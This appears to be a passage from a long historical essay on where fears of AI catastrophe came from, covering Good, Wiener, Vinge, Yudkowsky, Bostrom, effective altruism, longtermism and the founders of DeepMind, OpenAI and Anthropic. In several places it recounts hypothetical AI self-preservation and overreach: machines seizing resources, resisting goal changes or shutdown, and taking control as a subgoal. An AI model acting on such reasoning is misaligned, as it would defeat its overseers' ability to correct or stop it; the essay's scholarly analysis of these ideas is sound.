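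Bostrom gave the example of a superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. He attributed this to the mistake of treating a subgoal as a "supergoal", a word that Yudkowsky had used throughout *Creating Friendly AI* the year before. This shared jargon is good evidence that the idea passed from one man to the other. No such evidence links Huxley to More.

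Bostrom's example also improves on Good's, because his machine needs only more computing power, while Good's engages in political scheming. If even a goal like working out a sum can lead to disaster, P3 begins to look general. A few years later, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro stated the point generally, arguing that almost any system with a goal would develop "drives" to preserve itself, resist changes to its goal and acquire resources. Burden and colleagues describe how Bostrom built his account of instrumental convergence on this argument.

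Bostrom's circle may not deserve all the credit, though. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook credits nearly the same example to Minsky, who helped found the field of AI. In his version, a program built to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, might seize all the Earth's resources to make more powerful computers.

### Goertzel and the cosmists

Goertzel was on the Extropian list, worked for the Singularity Institute, and called *Creating Friendly AI* the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. But in 2010, the same year he published *A Cosmist Manifesto*, he wrote a blog post rejecting what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", that anyone who built advanced AGI without a proof of its safety would very probably end the human race.

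He thought AI could be dangerous. In 2012 he asked whether humanity should build a global "AI Nanny", a system of limited intelligence that would delay the Singularity until people understood it better. But he wanted to keep building AGI, a term he had popularized. So Cosmism belongs, if anywhere, in a history of the race to AGI. It can't be a source of the fear, because Yudkowsky and Bostrom had both published their fears about eight years before the manifesto.

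Moravec and Goertzel both wanted a posthuman future at least as much as Yudkowsky did, but neither came to share his fear of AI catastrophe. This suggests that the fear does not simply follow from wanting a posthuman future.

### Ancestors or adopted ancestors?

People who worry about AI today tend to trace the concern back a long way. *TASRA* (2023), a paper on the risks of AI to society, starts with Butler and Čapek and continues through Turing, Wiener and Good. If the transhumanists got the idea from these writers, they were passing on an older worry. Or they may have worked out the argument for themselves and claimed respectable precursors afterwards.

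The record suggests that I. J. Good's work influenced later thinking about AI catastrophe. Turing mentioned Butler by name, Good knew Turing well, Vinge quoted Good, Yudkowsky took up the Singularity after reading Vinge, and Bostrom used Yudkowsky's vocabulary. The link between Turing and Good is the weakest because it depends on remembered conversations, while the others are documented in writing. It would be very odd to credit the Extropians with the idea of an intelligence explosion, since Vinge had openly taken it from Good's 1965 paper.

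Transhumanists who worried about AI seem to have recognized Wiener as a predecessor only later, rather than learned from him. Muehlhauser leaves him out of the 2012 timeline, although he includes the plot of the 1966 novel *Colossus* and several largely forgotten writers. A LessWrong post, *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, describes its writer as "struck by the strong overlap" between Wiener's article and the website's discussions of AI, which suggests that the writer had not learned these ideas from Wiener. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky cited hardly any earlier work and did not mention the papers in which Good discussed a machine's aims and its power switch. As late as 2006, he wrote that "there are no existing major works to cite."

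Later researchers also disagree about where the history begins. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis on the theory of machine learning, names Vinge as the first person to recognise the danger, and credits Yudkowsky with popularising the concern and Bostrom with making it credible. Evidently, someone could learn the argument in 2016 without hearing of Wiener.

Even people who dislike transhumanist politics learned about the danger from transhumanists. Salvador Pueyo is an ecologist who, like Torres, wants to end economic growth. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, takes the standard account of the danger from Yudkowsky and Bostrom, but supposes that engineers have solved the technical problem and that superintelligent machines serve the market perfectly. In his scenario, firms that keep most of their earnings grow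 fastest, so competition favours those that pay people least. Wages fall to subsistence or to nothing, dividends disappear, and machines replace the managers, leaving humanity, including the rich, at the mercy of firms that nobody controls. Pueyo's reasons are ecological and economic, but he would probably not have written about superintelligence if transhumanists hadn't written about it first.

So the two readings fit different parts of the argument. P1 and the idea of an intelligence explosion came from Good by way of Vinge. Yudkowsky seems to have worked out P2 largely for himself, forty years after Wiener, and the people around him and Bostrom turned P3 into a general claim. They also introduced the term "existential risk" and founded the first institute devoted to the problem.

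If Yudkowsky reached P2 without Wiener's help, critics of the TESCREAL thesis can't argue that he learned it from Wiener. But they can make a stronger argument, that two people with very different outlooks arrived at the same worry independently. Wiener was thinking about draughts programs and nuclear war, and he wanted nothing to do with a race of posthumans. If people can reach the worry from such different starting points, it probably doesn't take a transhumanist to think of it.

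Transhumanists did, however, help organise the concern. In 1970, Good hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. They hadn't, and computer scientists left the subject alone for most of another twenty years. This was partly understandable, because AI repeatedly lost funding in that period and superintelligence must have seemed remote. The transhumanists took the problem seriously anyway, because they were already sure that superintelligence was coming. Without them the idea would still have existed, but there might have been no institute and very few full-time researchers working on it until much later.

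### "As the AGI finish line got closer"

In Truthdig, Torres gives a different order of events, writing that the TESCREALists first planned to reach utopia through AGI and that, "as the AGI finish line got closer", some of them began to worry that the plan might backfire.

Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky all raised the danger before any company was close to building AGI. Good wrote about the extermination of the human race in 1959, when a program that played draughts was news. Vinge gave his talk seventeen years before DeepMind was founded. Yudkowsky changed his mind because he had thought harder about goals, not because a new machine had alarmed him.

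A weaker version of Torres's account could still be true, because these people all *thought* AGI was close. Good considered it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Vinge expected one within thirty years. Perhaps people start to worry about AI when they come to believe, rightly or wrongly, that AGI will arrive in their lifetimes. That would also explain the open letters and public alarm of 2023, which did follow a real advance. But this explanation applies to anyone who expects AGI soon, whether or not they have a posthuman utopia in mind.

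Good seems to have followed this course. His assistant, Leslie Pendleton, told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. In a short autobiography from 1998, when he was in his eighties, Good wrote that he suspected "survival" in his famous opening sentence should now read "extinction", because international competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines. No record connects his change of mind with the Extropians.

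### What the archives could settle

The most important missing documents are the Extropian list's earliest messages. Muehlhauser wrote that subscribers had agreed to keep everything before 1998 private. Wei Dai, another participant, pointed out that the public archive included messages from 1996 and 1997, and Muehlhauser conceded that he had probably got the year wrong. The messages from 1991 to 1995 are still missing, and that period includes Vinge's talk and Bostrom's arrival. If members were already sharing Good's 1970 paper or Wiener's article, the older writers are ancestors of P2 and P3 as well as P1. If nobody mentions them, Yudkowsky's claim that there was nothing to cite becomes easier to believe.

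Good's letters might show whether he discussed the danger with Turing, Wiener or Minsky, and Vinge's might show what he learned from Minsky while they were preparing *True Names*. A dated record of Minsky's remark about the Riemann hypothesis would be especially useful, because it could show that an AI researcher had the general idea behind P3 before the Extropians started their mailing list in 1991.

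A citation study could test whether computer scientists kept the concern about AI catastrophe alive independently of transhumanists. It would collect every paper that cites Wiener's 1960 article or Good's 1965 paper for its warning, and sort them by year and by whether they also cite Vinge, Yudkowsky or Bostrom. A small but steady number of papers between 1970 and 2000 that cite none of those three would suggest that computer science had its own continuing tradition. If the citations begin only after *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, and nearly always come with one to Bostrom, then most researchers found Wiener and Good through the transhumanists.

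## Are effective altruism and longtermism ancestors of the concern?

Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism are all too young, as organised movements, to have started the concern about AI catastrophe. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a long plan for a friendly superintelligence, gives its launch date as 15 June 2001. Bostrom had a first version of *Existential Risks* ready in 2001, and the paper appeared in 2002. LessWrong opened in February 2009 (*History of Less Wrong*). Effective altruists chose their name in December 2011, and MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" in October 2017, at least sixteen years after the concern first appeared in print.

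The three movements could still have spread the concern to people who would never have joined an Extropian mailing list, and could have added something of their own.

### Older than their names

Some Rationalist ideas are older than LessWrong, which Yudkowsky started with essays he had already posted on Overcoming Bias, a blog he and Robin Hanson had written since 2006. Some of LessWrong's first users came from SL4, his transhumanist mailing list. So Rationalism grew partly out of transhumanism, as Torres says, but Yudkowsky, its founder, had been worried about AI for years before there were any Rationalists.

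The phrase "effective altruism" was in use years before a charity took it as its name. MacAskill's *The history of the term ‘effective altruism’* describes how seventeen people in and around Oxford spent weeks choosing a name for their new charity. They considered options such as "Rational Altruist Community" and "Big Visions Network", and voted on 5 December 2011. Yudkowsky had used the phrase "effective altruist" in 2007, and someone called Anand had written a page headed "EffectiveAltruism" on the SL4 wiki in January 2003. Anand thought it commendable to give $1,000 to an AIDS foundation, but thought the same money could do greater and more lasting good if it supported work on the Singularity.

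That is much of the later case for spending charitable money on AI, and a transhumanist made it almost nine years before the Oxford vote. The Oxford group may not have read the page, though. They were combining words like "rational", "optimal" and "effective" with words like "altruism" and "philanthropy", so they could easily have come up with the phrase themselves. When a reader offered Yudkowsky the credit, he replied that "there's only so many things you can call it", though he also called his own earlier use "not-quite-coincidental." In any case, the worry about AI began before 2003.

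### Did Rationalists turn to ethics?

In Truthdig, Torres describes effective altruism as what happens when Rationalists "pivot to questions of ethics." The movement's founders instead trace it to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that if you would ruin your clothes to pull a drowning child out of a pond, you should also give up luxuries to save children dying of poverty far away.

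Ord and MacAskill (2016) told the rest of the story to a conference of effective altruists in San Francisco. In 2005 Ord, then a graduate student at Oxford, had to write an essay on whether we ought to give up a luxury whenever doing so would let us save a life. He read Singer and another philosopher, Peter Unger, and decided to give away most of what he would ever earn. In 2006 he began planning an organisation for people who wanted to do the same. MacAskill had also been reading Singer, and had spent a summer raising money for the aid charity Care International. The two met in a college graveyard in spring 2009 and talked for five hours instead of the planned one. Later that year they launched Giving What We Can, whose 23 founding members promised a tenth of their income to effective charities.

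GiveWell, an American organisation that assesses charities, had begun separately in 2007. At first it looked at several kinds of charity, including education for disadvantaged children in New York, but it later concentrated on global poverty because the same money helped people in poor countries far more.

Ord and MacAskill were speaking to their own supporters and may have remembered the movement's beginnings in a flattering way. But in the same talk Ord volunteered that Rationalists had been one of the threads that made up the movement, along with Felicifia, a web forum where utilitarians had been meeting since 2006. He probably wouldn't have brought up Yudkowsky if he were trying to hide a debt to him. The dates also support Ord's account, since he wrote his essay before Overcoming Bias existed and four years before LessWrong. Torres's description may fit the LessWrong readers who were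 discussing what they called "optimal philanthropy", but it doesn't fit Ord, MacAskill or GiveWell.

### How the charities met AI

Ord worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and was involved with both Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. He says he introduced their readers to GiveWell, and that it was "a marriage made in heaven" because the readers wanted to think about charity quantitatively. In this case the charity people influenced the Rationalists, the reverse of what Torres describes.

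The worry about extinction came to the charity people from Ord's side of Oxford. He brought up existential risk in the graveyard, along with intestinal worms and the ethics of eating meat, and MacAskill "thought he was literally insane." So one of the two founders of Giving What We Can already had the worry at their first meeting, but it was not what attracted the other. Ord's job at Bostrom's institute is much better evidence of a link than the shared offices Torres mentions. (In its early days the Centre for Effective Altruism had no office, and spent a summer working on a balcony above a medieval hall.)

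The best record of how the worry reached effective altruists is *Singularity Summit* (2010), a short GiveWell blog post. In it, GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote that everything he knew about the danger of AI came from LessWrong, Overcoming Bias and conversations with Michael Vassar, the president of Yudkowsky's institute. His statement meets Skinner's hardest condition, that the later thinker got the idea from nobody else.

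Karnofsky thought the risks were enormous and that it was a shame so many people laughed at them. He still didn't recommend giving money to the institute, and he explained why on LessWrong in 2012. One reason was that the institute had ignored the difference between an agent, which acts on its own conclusions, and a tool like Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driver to decide. He thought advanced AI would probably work as a tool, and that a tool would be much safer.

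By September 2016 Karnofsky had changed his mind. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016), he says he first encountered the problem in 2007 and wondered why hardly anyone with relevant expertise seemed concerned. He guessed that AI researchers had strong reasons not to worry and weren't bothering to explain them. Then he got to know some of them, saw how people received Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and heard reports of a safety conference in Puerto Rico. He concluded that the experts he had been deferring to didn't exist, because the problem belonged to no established field.

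Karnofsky calls his shift from sceptic to advocate a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to take on AI risk. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, grew out of a collaboration that GiveWell began in 2011 with a wealthy fund called Good Ventures. Karnofsky was surprised by how little attention the problem had received, and thought effective altruists deserved much of the credit for the attention it did get.

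Effective altruists brought in people as well as money. Giving What We Can grew from 23 members to almost 2,000 in six and a half years. In 2011 MacAskill and Ben Todd launched 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good through their careers. In 2016 MacAskill told the conference that hundreds of people a year were making significant changes to their plans because of it. These figures show how many people the movement could reach, but many of those people presumably went into causes other than AI safety.

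Effective altruism therefore helped spread a concern about AI that it got largely from Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's circles. Its charitable side came from Singer. Torres's claim that effective altruism grew out of Rationalism is mostly wrong about the movement's origins, though GiveWell, at least, did learn to worry about AI mostly from Rationalists. Even so, Karnofsky didn't champion the argument until nine years after hearing it, and he says he was waiting for evidence about experts, not for a better account of utopia.

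### Where the priority claim came from

Besides money and recruits, longtermists contributed P5, the claim that future lives make this risk a higher priority than other causes. The idea is much older than the word "longtermism", and one version is unrelated to transhumanism.

That version comes from Derek Parfit, an Oxford moral philosopher who later supervised Ord's doctorate. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger than the difference between peace and the first war, though most people would say the opposite. His reason was that a few survivors could eventually rebuild civilisation, and the Earth would stay habitable for perhaps another billion years. Ord told the San Francisco conference that this chapter struck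 him as very powerful. He also described the concern about existential risk as "a natural generalization" of his parents' generation's campaign against nuclear weapons.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, reached a similar conclusion by estimating how many people the stars could support. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars, and that a planet-sized computer at each could perform 10^42 operations a second. Simulating a human mind might take 10^17 operations a second, so 10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38 people could live there at once. Humanity loses roughly that many lives for every century it delays colonizing the supercluster. With only biological people, ten billion to a star, there could still be 10^23.

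Bostrom argued that safety matters more than speed, although his argument up to this point seems to favour building everything as fast as possible, and an accelerationist could adopt it. Galaxies last for billions of years, while nothing we do is likely to hurry or delay technology by more than a few decades, so whether humanity reaches the stars matters far more than when. He calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years, and concluded that utilitarians should replace "maximise expected utility" with the simpler rule "Minimize existential risk!"

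This is P5 in full, and it has two kinds of ancestor. The numbers come from transhumanists and people close to them. Bostrom's footnotes cite Moravec, Kurzweil, Vinge and the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler. The utilitarian tradition supplies the moral principles that everyone's welfare adds up and that a life counts equally whenever it is lived. Bostrom doesn't cite Parfit, but he thanks two moral philosophers, John Broome and Roger Crisp, in the same sentence as Hanson from the Extropian list.

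Both lines reached Nick Beckstead. In 2010 he argued with Karnofsky in the comments under GiveWell's post and referred him to Parfit's discussion of mistakes in "moral mathematics." Three years later he completed a doctoral thesis at Rutgers, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. Its main claim was that what matters most is the general course our descendants take over millions, billions and trillions of years. The *History of EA* on the Effective Altruism Forum also names "Astronomical Waste" as an influence on longtermism and on many effective altruists who work on existential risk. So Torres is right that longtermism has a transhumanist ancestor.

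We can test how much P5 depends on the transhumanists by removing everything they supplied. Suppose nobody ever leaves the Earth or uploads a mind, and humanity has only a 0.1 per cent chance of lasting the billion years until the planet becomes uninhabitable. That chance alone adds a million years to our expected future. If ten billion people live in each century, that is 100 trillion people in expectation, more than 12,000 times the number now alive. This is far smaller than Bostrom's 10^38 but large enough for P5, so someone who had read only Parfit could have reached the same conclusion.

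P5 was in print by 1984, early enough to be a source of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's fear, but at first they relied on it little. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* makes four points about what is special about such risks, and only the last mentions future generations, as a factor by which to multiply the harm. Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that the consequences of success or failure grow "the farther into the future you look", but most of his introduction is about how a friendly machine ought to behave. Good and Wiener had described the danger decades earlier without any calculations about future people. "Astronomical Waste" doesn't mention AI as a danger, and its argument would support worrying about asteroids equally well.

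MacAskill may be an exception. In 2009 he thought it was mad to worry about existential risk, and he later became one of the leading longtermists, so perhaps the philosophy persuaded him first and the worry about AI followed. If so, P5 helped spread the concern among philosophers, even though it didn't start it.

### Does the fear need future lives?

Torres writes that, for a longtermist, the eight billion deaths in an AI catastrophe would be bad but the "nonbirth" of trillions of future people would be much worse. Brennan considers this philosophy irrelevant if someone thinks AI might kill everybody within thirty years.

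Some longtermists have said much the same. When MacAskill explained why the movement needed a new word, one of his reasons was that a person could care a lot about existential risk without caring particularly about the distant future, if they thought extinction was likely enough this century. Bostrom himself considered what would follow if we had duties only to people who exist now or are going to exist anyway. Sudden extinction would then cost each of six billion people about forty years of life. He thought this put it in the same "big ballpark" as world poverty, hunger and disease, which would make reducing the risk "a very important but not completely dominating concern." That is a fair description of someone who accepts P1 to P4 and rejects P5. (Bostrom added that the stakes would rise again if people now alive might live for billions of years, but that part of his argument really does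 need transhumanism.)

The argument between Beckstead and Karnofsky shows what P5 changes. Beckstead pointed out that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 70 million expected lives, "counting only people who already exist." But it is hard to know whether a donation could lower the risk at all. In 2016 MacAskill estimated that GiveWell had moved over $100 million to its top charities in the past year, saving at least 10,000 lives. With seven billion people alive, spending the same money on AI safety would match that if it cut the chance of extinction by one in 700,000. If we also count the 100 trillion future people from the cautious calculation above, a cut of one in ten billion would be enough.

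So P5 makes the biggest difference to people who think AI is a remote danger or that their money would barely affect it. Both were easy to believe in 2003, when Anand was recommending work on the Singularity over AIDS charities. In 2010 a commenter named Paul Crowley suggested to Karnofsky that, for anyone who values total utility, even the most efficient charity for people alive today could hardly compete with a small reduction in existential risk.

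Karnofsky agreed with the statement "if taken literally" but thought it fell far short of a reason to donate. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the number, but he had no idea how likely Yudkowsky's institute was to succeed. He was also bothered that most of the arguments he heard would sound equally good whatever the facts were about the world, the project or the people running it. This is a serious objection to P5 as a guide to giving, and it's telling that it came from the person who moved so much money towards AI.

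P5 also gives very little extra reason to worry to people who fear AI but don't expect later centuries to be much safer, although such pessimists might seem the people it would worry most. Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, challenges the idea that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, and the difficulty is greatest for pessimists. Suppose humanity faces a 20 per cent risk of extinction in every century, for ever. The expected number of centuries we survive is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. Cutting this century's risk to 19 per cent raises that number to 0.81 × 5 = 4.05, a gain of just five years, because another disaster would probably wipe us out soon afterwards. To reach astronomical numbers, a longtermist has to assume that the danger falls sharply after the present period.

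Torres has a good reply, which is that longtermism could have determined which dangers people studied and funded even if they could have been afraid without it. The scoring system that Cremer reported is evidence for this, since it also added points for working on longtermist causes such as AGI safety and subtracted them for working on global poverty or climate change. But that system was a test rather than a policy, and Brennan points out that the large funders generally keep a "portfolio" that includes charities for people alive today. Brennan also argues that caring about future people is not unusual, since most of the harm from climate change will fall on people who haven't been born.

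Even so, how much weight people give to future lives affects which disasters they think are worth preventing. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom classed moderate global warming as an "endurable" risk because humanity could recover from it. If we count only the living, a disaster that killed a billion people would be about an eighth as bad as extinction. If we also count 100 trillion future people, it would be about a hundred-thousandth as bad, provided the survivors rebuilt. Anyone who took the second figure seriously would spend nearly all their money on preventing extinction and very little on preventing AI accidents that would not cause it, however terrible.

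But longtermists may have changed less than this arithmetic suggests. In *Why haven’t we seen a promising longtermist intervention yet?*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum complains that longtermism is "boring, disappointing, overly philosophical, and insufficiently practical", and that people who find it radical have usually confused it with something else, like transhumanism. If longtermists have no promising project of their own, their main contribution to AI safety was to give people another reason to do work that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had already begun.

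## How much today's AI companies and worried researchers owe to these movements

Transhumanists, Rationalists and effective altruists helped start the three best-known AGI companies. They put early money into DeepMind and Anthropic, and their writings helped persuade some of the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI that AGI was possible, dangerous or both. These movements had less influence on the most prominent scientists who fear AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had heard the arguments years earlier but changed their minds only when they saw what new AI systems could do.

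### DeepMind

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, worked in the late 1990s for Webmind, Goertzel's start-up in New York. A few years later, he suggested the term AGI when Goertzel emailed friends for a book title less controversial than "Real AI." Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he didn't love the phrase but liked the alternatives less. He sees its connection with the psychologists' *g* as one advantage. Gebru and Torres could fairly cite this, since it means that the man who spread the term knew of its link with psychometrics and welcomed it. But Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had already used the phrase in a 1997 article about future technology and its risks, as Goertzel learned only later.

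Kurzweil was Legg's biggest influence. In 2023 Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that in about 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he came to expect human-level AI within a few decades. He barely changed his forecast afterwards, and at the end of 2011 he gave 2025 as the most likely year. In the early 2000s, talking about AGI "would put you on the lunatic fringe", according to Legg's encyclopedia entry, *Shane Legg*. Someone who founds an AGI company in those conditions needs a reason to think it will work, and Legg's statement that he got his from a singularitarian is about as good as evidence of descent gets.

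He also had an ordinary scientific education. USI's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), the notice of his doctoral defence in Lugano, describes a thesis on AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfectly intelligent agent that his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had built from decision theory and Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. Legg then won a $10,000 prize named after the Singularity Institute and a research grant from the Swiss National Science Foundation, according to his speaker's biography on Lecture List. So both the movement and the scientific establishment funded him before DeepMind existed. He already feared the technology he wanted to build, and in 2011 he told LessWrong that AI was his number one risk for the century.

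DeepMind found its first big investor through Yudkowsky. Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Yudkowsky introduced them to Peter Thiel at a party at Thiel's house, and that Thiel's fund then invested about $2.25 million. The money went toward building AGI and has no obvious connection with the fear of it.

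Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers behind Skype, also invested early in DeepMind, as Truthdig notes, but he was afraid of AI. He had learned of the danger from Yudkowsky's essays. The philosopher Huw Price, who shared a taxi with him in Copenhagen in 2011, recalls in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013) that Tallinn said he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer. Tallinn gave much the same warning to a conference of physicists in the city that August, according to the blog post *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011). He has described his investments as partly a way to keep an eye on the companies, so his fear of AGI contributed to its funding.

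Hassabis fits this account less well. He was a chess prodigy and games designer who had wanted to build thinking machines since his teens, and he took a doctorate in neuroscience to learn how brains think. He would probably have tried to build AGI without help from transhumanists, though he might have had trouble raising the money.

### OpenAI

In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." He recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject. People who want to stop such machines from being built still quote the post, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) does.

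That May he told Elon Musk in an email that he thought almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, someone other than Google should do it first. The email became public years later, when Musk sued OpenAI. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes the same reasoning in general terms. People who believe transformative AI is inevitable feel pressure to build it before their rivals, and so help to bring it about. Fisher and Severini find an early version in Vinge's 1993 talk, where the human desire for competitive advantage is one of the forces leading to the Singularity.

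Musk's worry about AI predated *Superintelligence*. By most accounts it began in 2012, when Hassabis told him that a colony on Mars would be no refuge from a hostile AI. In August 2014 Musk tweeted that the book was worth reading and that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He has often described a quarrel in which Larry Page, Google's co-founder, called him a "speciesist" for preferring human beings to digital minds. If Musk's account is right, Page hoped for a posthuman future without fearing it, and Musk helped found OpenAI partly because that attitude alarmed him.

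The most quoted evidence is a February 2023 tweet in which Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, and that "certainly he got many of us interested in AGI." Altman also credited him with helping DeepMind get funding and with being critical to the decision to start OpenAI. By then Yudkowsky was arguing that companies like Altman's would kill everyone, so Altman may have been teasing him. But the New York Times later that year reported the same about DeepMind, and Altman had little to gain by inventing the rest. The tweet is strong evidence that Yudkowsky influenced people trying to build AGI.

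Some of OpenAI's founders had other reasons. Ilya Sutskever, its first research director, was a student of Hinton's who had helped show in 2012 that large neural networks could recognise images far better than older programs. He had good technical grounds for thinking bigger networks would do more. Effective altruists arrived later, when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and Karnofsky took a seat on the board, hoping to influence its work on safety. By 2019 OpenAI needed much more than charities could give, and took a billion dollars from Microsoft.

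### Anthropic

Anthropic has the closest ties to effective altruism of the three. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, was an early member of Giving What We Can and had advised Open Philanthropy on AI. His sister Daniela, the company's president, is married to Karnofsky. When the Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI to start the company in 2021, Tallinn led the first round of investment, worth $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried led the second round, worth $580 million, a year later.

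These investors backed Anthropic because its founders said they took the danger more seriously than OpenAI did, and not simply for a good return. Amodei has put the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 per cent. Tallinn was uneasy about the result, and told the news site Semafor in 2023 that a company focused on safety was a good thing, but that he had also helped AI companies to multiply.

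The founders had scientific reasons too. While working on speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu, Amodei noticed that networks kept improving as they grew. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, a physicist who later co-founded Anthropic, showed with Amodei and others that a language model's errors fall smoothly and predictably as its size, data and computing power increase. Anyone who believed that result had a reason to expect powerful AI soon, whatever they thought of posthumans. Within three years of Anthropic's founding, Amazon and Google had promised it billions of dollars.

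| Tie | Influence on building AGI | Influence on fearing it | Other motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, Goertzel and Kurzweil (DeepMind) | Strong | Some, through LessWrong | Academic research on AIXI |
| Thiel's investment (DeepMind) | Strong | None known | Profit |
| Tallinn's investment (DeepMind) | Some | Strong | Profit, probably minor |
| Yudkowsky and Altman (OpenAI) | Strong, by Altman's account | Some | Competing with Google |
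| Musk and *Superintelligence* (OpenAI) | Indirect | Some, after Hassabis | Rivalry with Page |
| Effective altruists (Anthropic) | Strong | Strong | Results on scaling, then profit |

### Would companies have built AGI anyway?

Torres now argues that every major company in the race came directly out of the movement, and that profit mattered little until ChatGPT. The first claim is nearly right about these three companies, but the second is wrong. Google paid a reported £400 million for DeepMind in 2014, and Microsoft first invested in OpenAI three years before ChatGPT. Neither Google nor Microsoft needed a view about the far future to see that such research might make money.

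Other people were also working towards similar machines. Facebook hired Yann LeCun in 2013 to run a laboratory whose long-term aim was human-level AI, and LeCun has always dismissed the idea that AI might wipe us out. The transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, came in 2017 from Google researchers who were trying to improve machine translation. Without Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Thiel, people would still have built large language models, and some company would have noticed how well they worked when they were made bigger. That might have happened several years later, and the people in charge might never have talked about extinction.

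Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) reports Gebru's view that Musk, Altman and Amodei are marketing their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" to escape liability under existing laws. They may well benefit in that way now, and marketing can explain why a chief executive repeats warnings about AI. But it doesn't explain why Altman, Musk and Legg first gave them. Altman and Musk were warning about AI before OpenAI had anything to sell, and Legg was doing so when only a small circle knew his name.

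### Russell, Hinton and Bengio

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was the first of the three scientists to worry. He and Peter Norvig ended the 1995 edition of their textbook with a section on what would happen if AI researchers succeeded. By 2009 the book discussed Good, Yudkowsky and Omohundro, so Russell, Norvig or both were reading the movement's work. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell recalls a 2013 talk in London where he listed five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity, including everybody dying and everybody living for ever. He chose superintelligent AI, because it might help us avoid the first and achieve the second. That sounds a good deal like transhumanism, and Torres could fairly cite it as evidence.

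Russell's argument, however, comes mainly from his own field. Russell thinks computer scientists are wrong to give programs fixed objectives. He takes this point from Wiener and often quotes Wiener's line about the purpose put into the machine. By 1998 he had proposed that machines learn what people want by watching them. Even Grba (2025), a hostile reader, describes Russell's book in *Insidious Imaginaries* as an extrapolation from existing programs that pursue fixed human objectives. Grba thinks Russell wrongly assumes that human interests are universal and free of conflict, but this criticizes Russell's remedy more than his worry.

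Russell depends more on others for P3. His example is a robot told to fetch coffee, which will resist being switched off because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Omohundro and Bostrom had published that reasoning before him, and Russell wrote an admiring blurb for *Superintelligence*. Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million to launch his research centre in 2016. So in Russell's case, P2 doesn't descend from the bundle, P3 may in part, and the movement helped him hire people.

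Hinton's change of mind is the clearest evidence against descent from these movements. He had encountered Bostrom's argument by 2015, when a New Yorker reporter found both men at the same meeting. Hinton told the reporter that he didn't expect human-level AI before 2070 and worried about governments using it to terrorise people. His view had changed by the time he left Google in May 2023. After years of trying to make computers learn more like brains, he had come to suspect that the digital method was already better. People can pass on knowledge only slowly, by talking, whereas thousands of copies of one model can each learn something different and share it at once. He was also struck that a Google language model could explain why a joke was funny.

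Critics of the concern sometimes attribute it to temperament. Hinton told MIT Technology Review that optimists and pessimists differ in temperament, and that he was "mildly depressed". Fisher and Severini use this remark to show that the disagreement isn't purely technical. They may be right, but Hinton's temperament presumably hadn't changed much since 2015, whereas his opinion had. In his talks that spring he also said that a machine able to set its own subgoals would soon see that gaining control was a useful one. This is P3, in a form close to Bostrom's. Hinton didn't say where he got the idea, and he could have picked it up from Bostrom, Russell or his own knowledge of how such systems work.

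Bengio's case falls between the other two. By his own account, he had heard about the danger from students and had read Russell's book, but he thought human-level AI was too far off to worry about. ChatGPT changed his mind within a few months, and he has written of lying awake thinking about his grandson's future. In 2023 he put the chance of a catastrophe at 20 per cent. When he explained his reasons that May, he used the movement's terms, which prompted Gebru's tweet about him.

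Bengio took arguments as well as vocabulary from these movements, returning to ideas he had once set aside. Without Russell and Bostrom, he might have needed longer to work out why a machine would resist correction. But the arguments alone had left him unmoved for years, and he might well have become anxious about ChatGPT without them. So "descends" is too strong a word for Bengio's concern, and much too strong for Hinton's.

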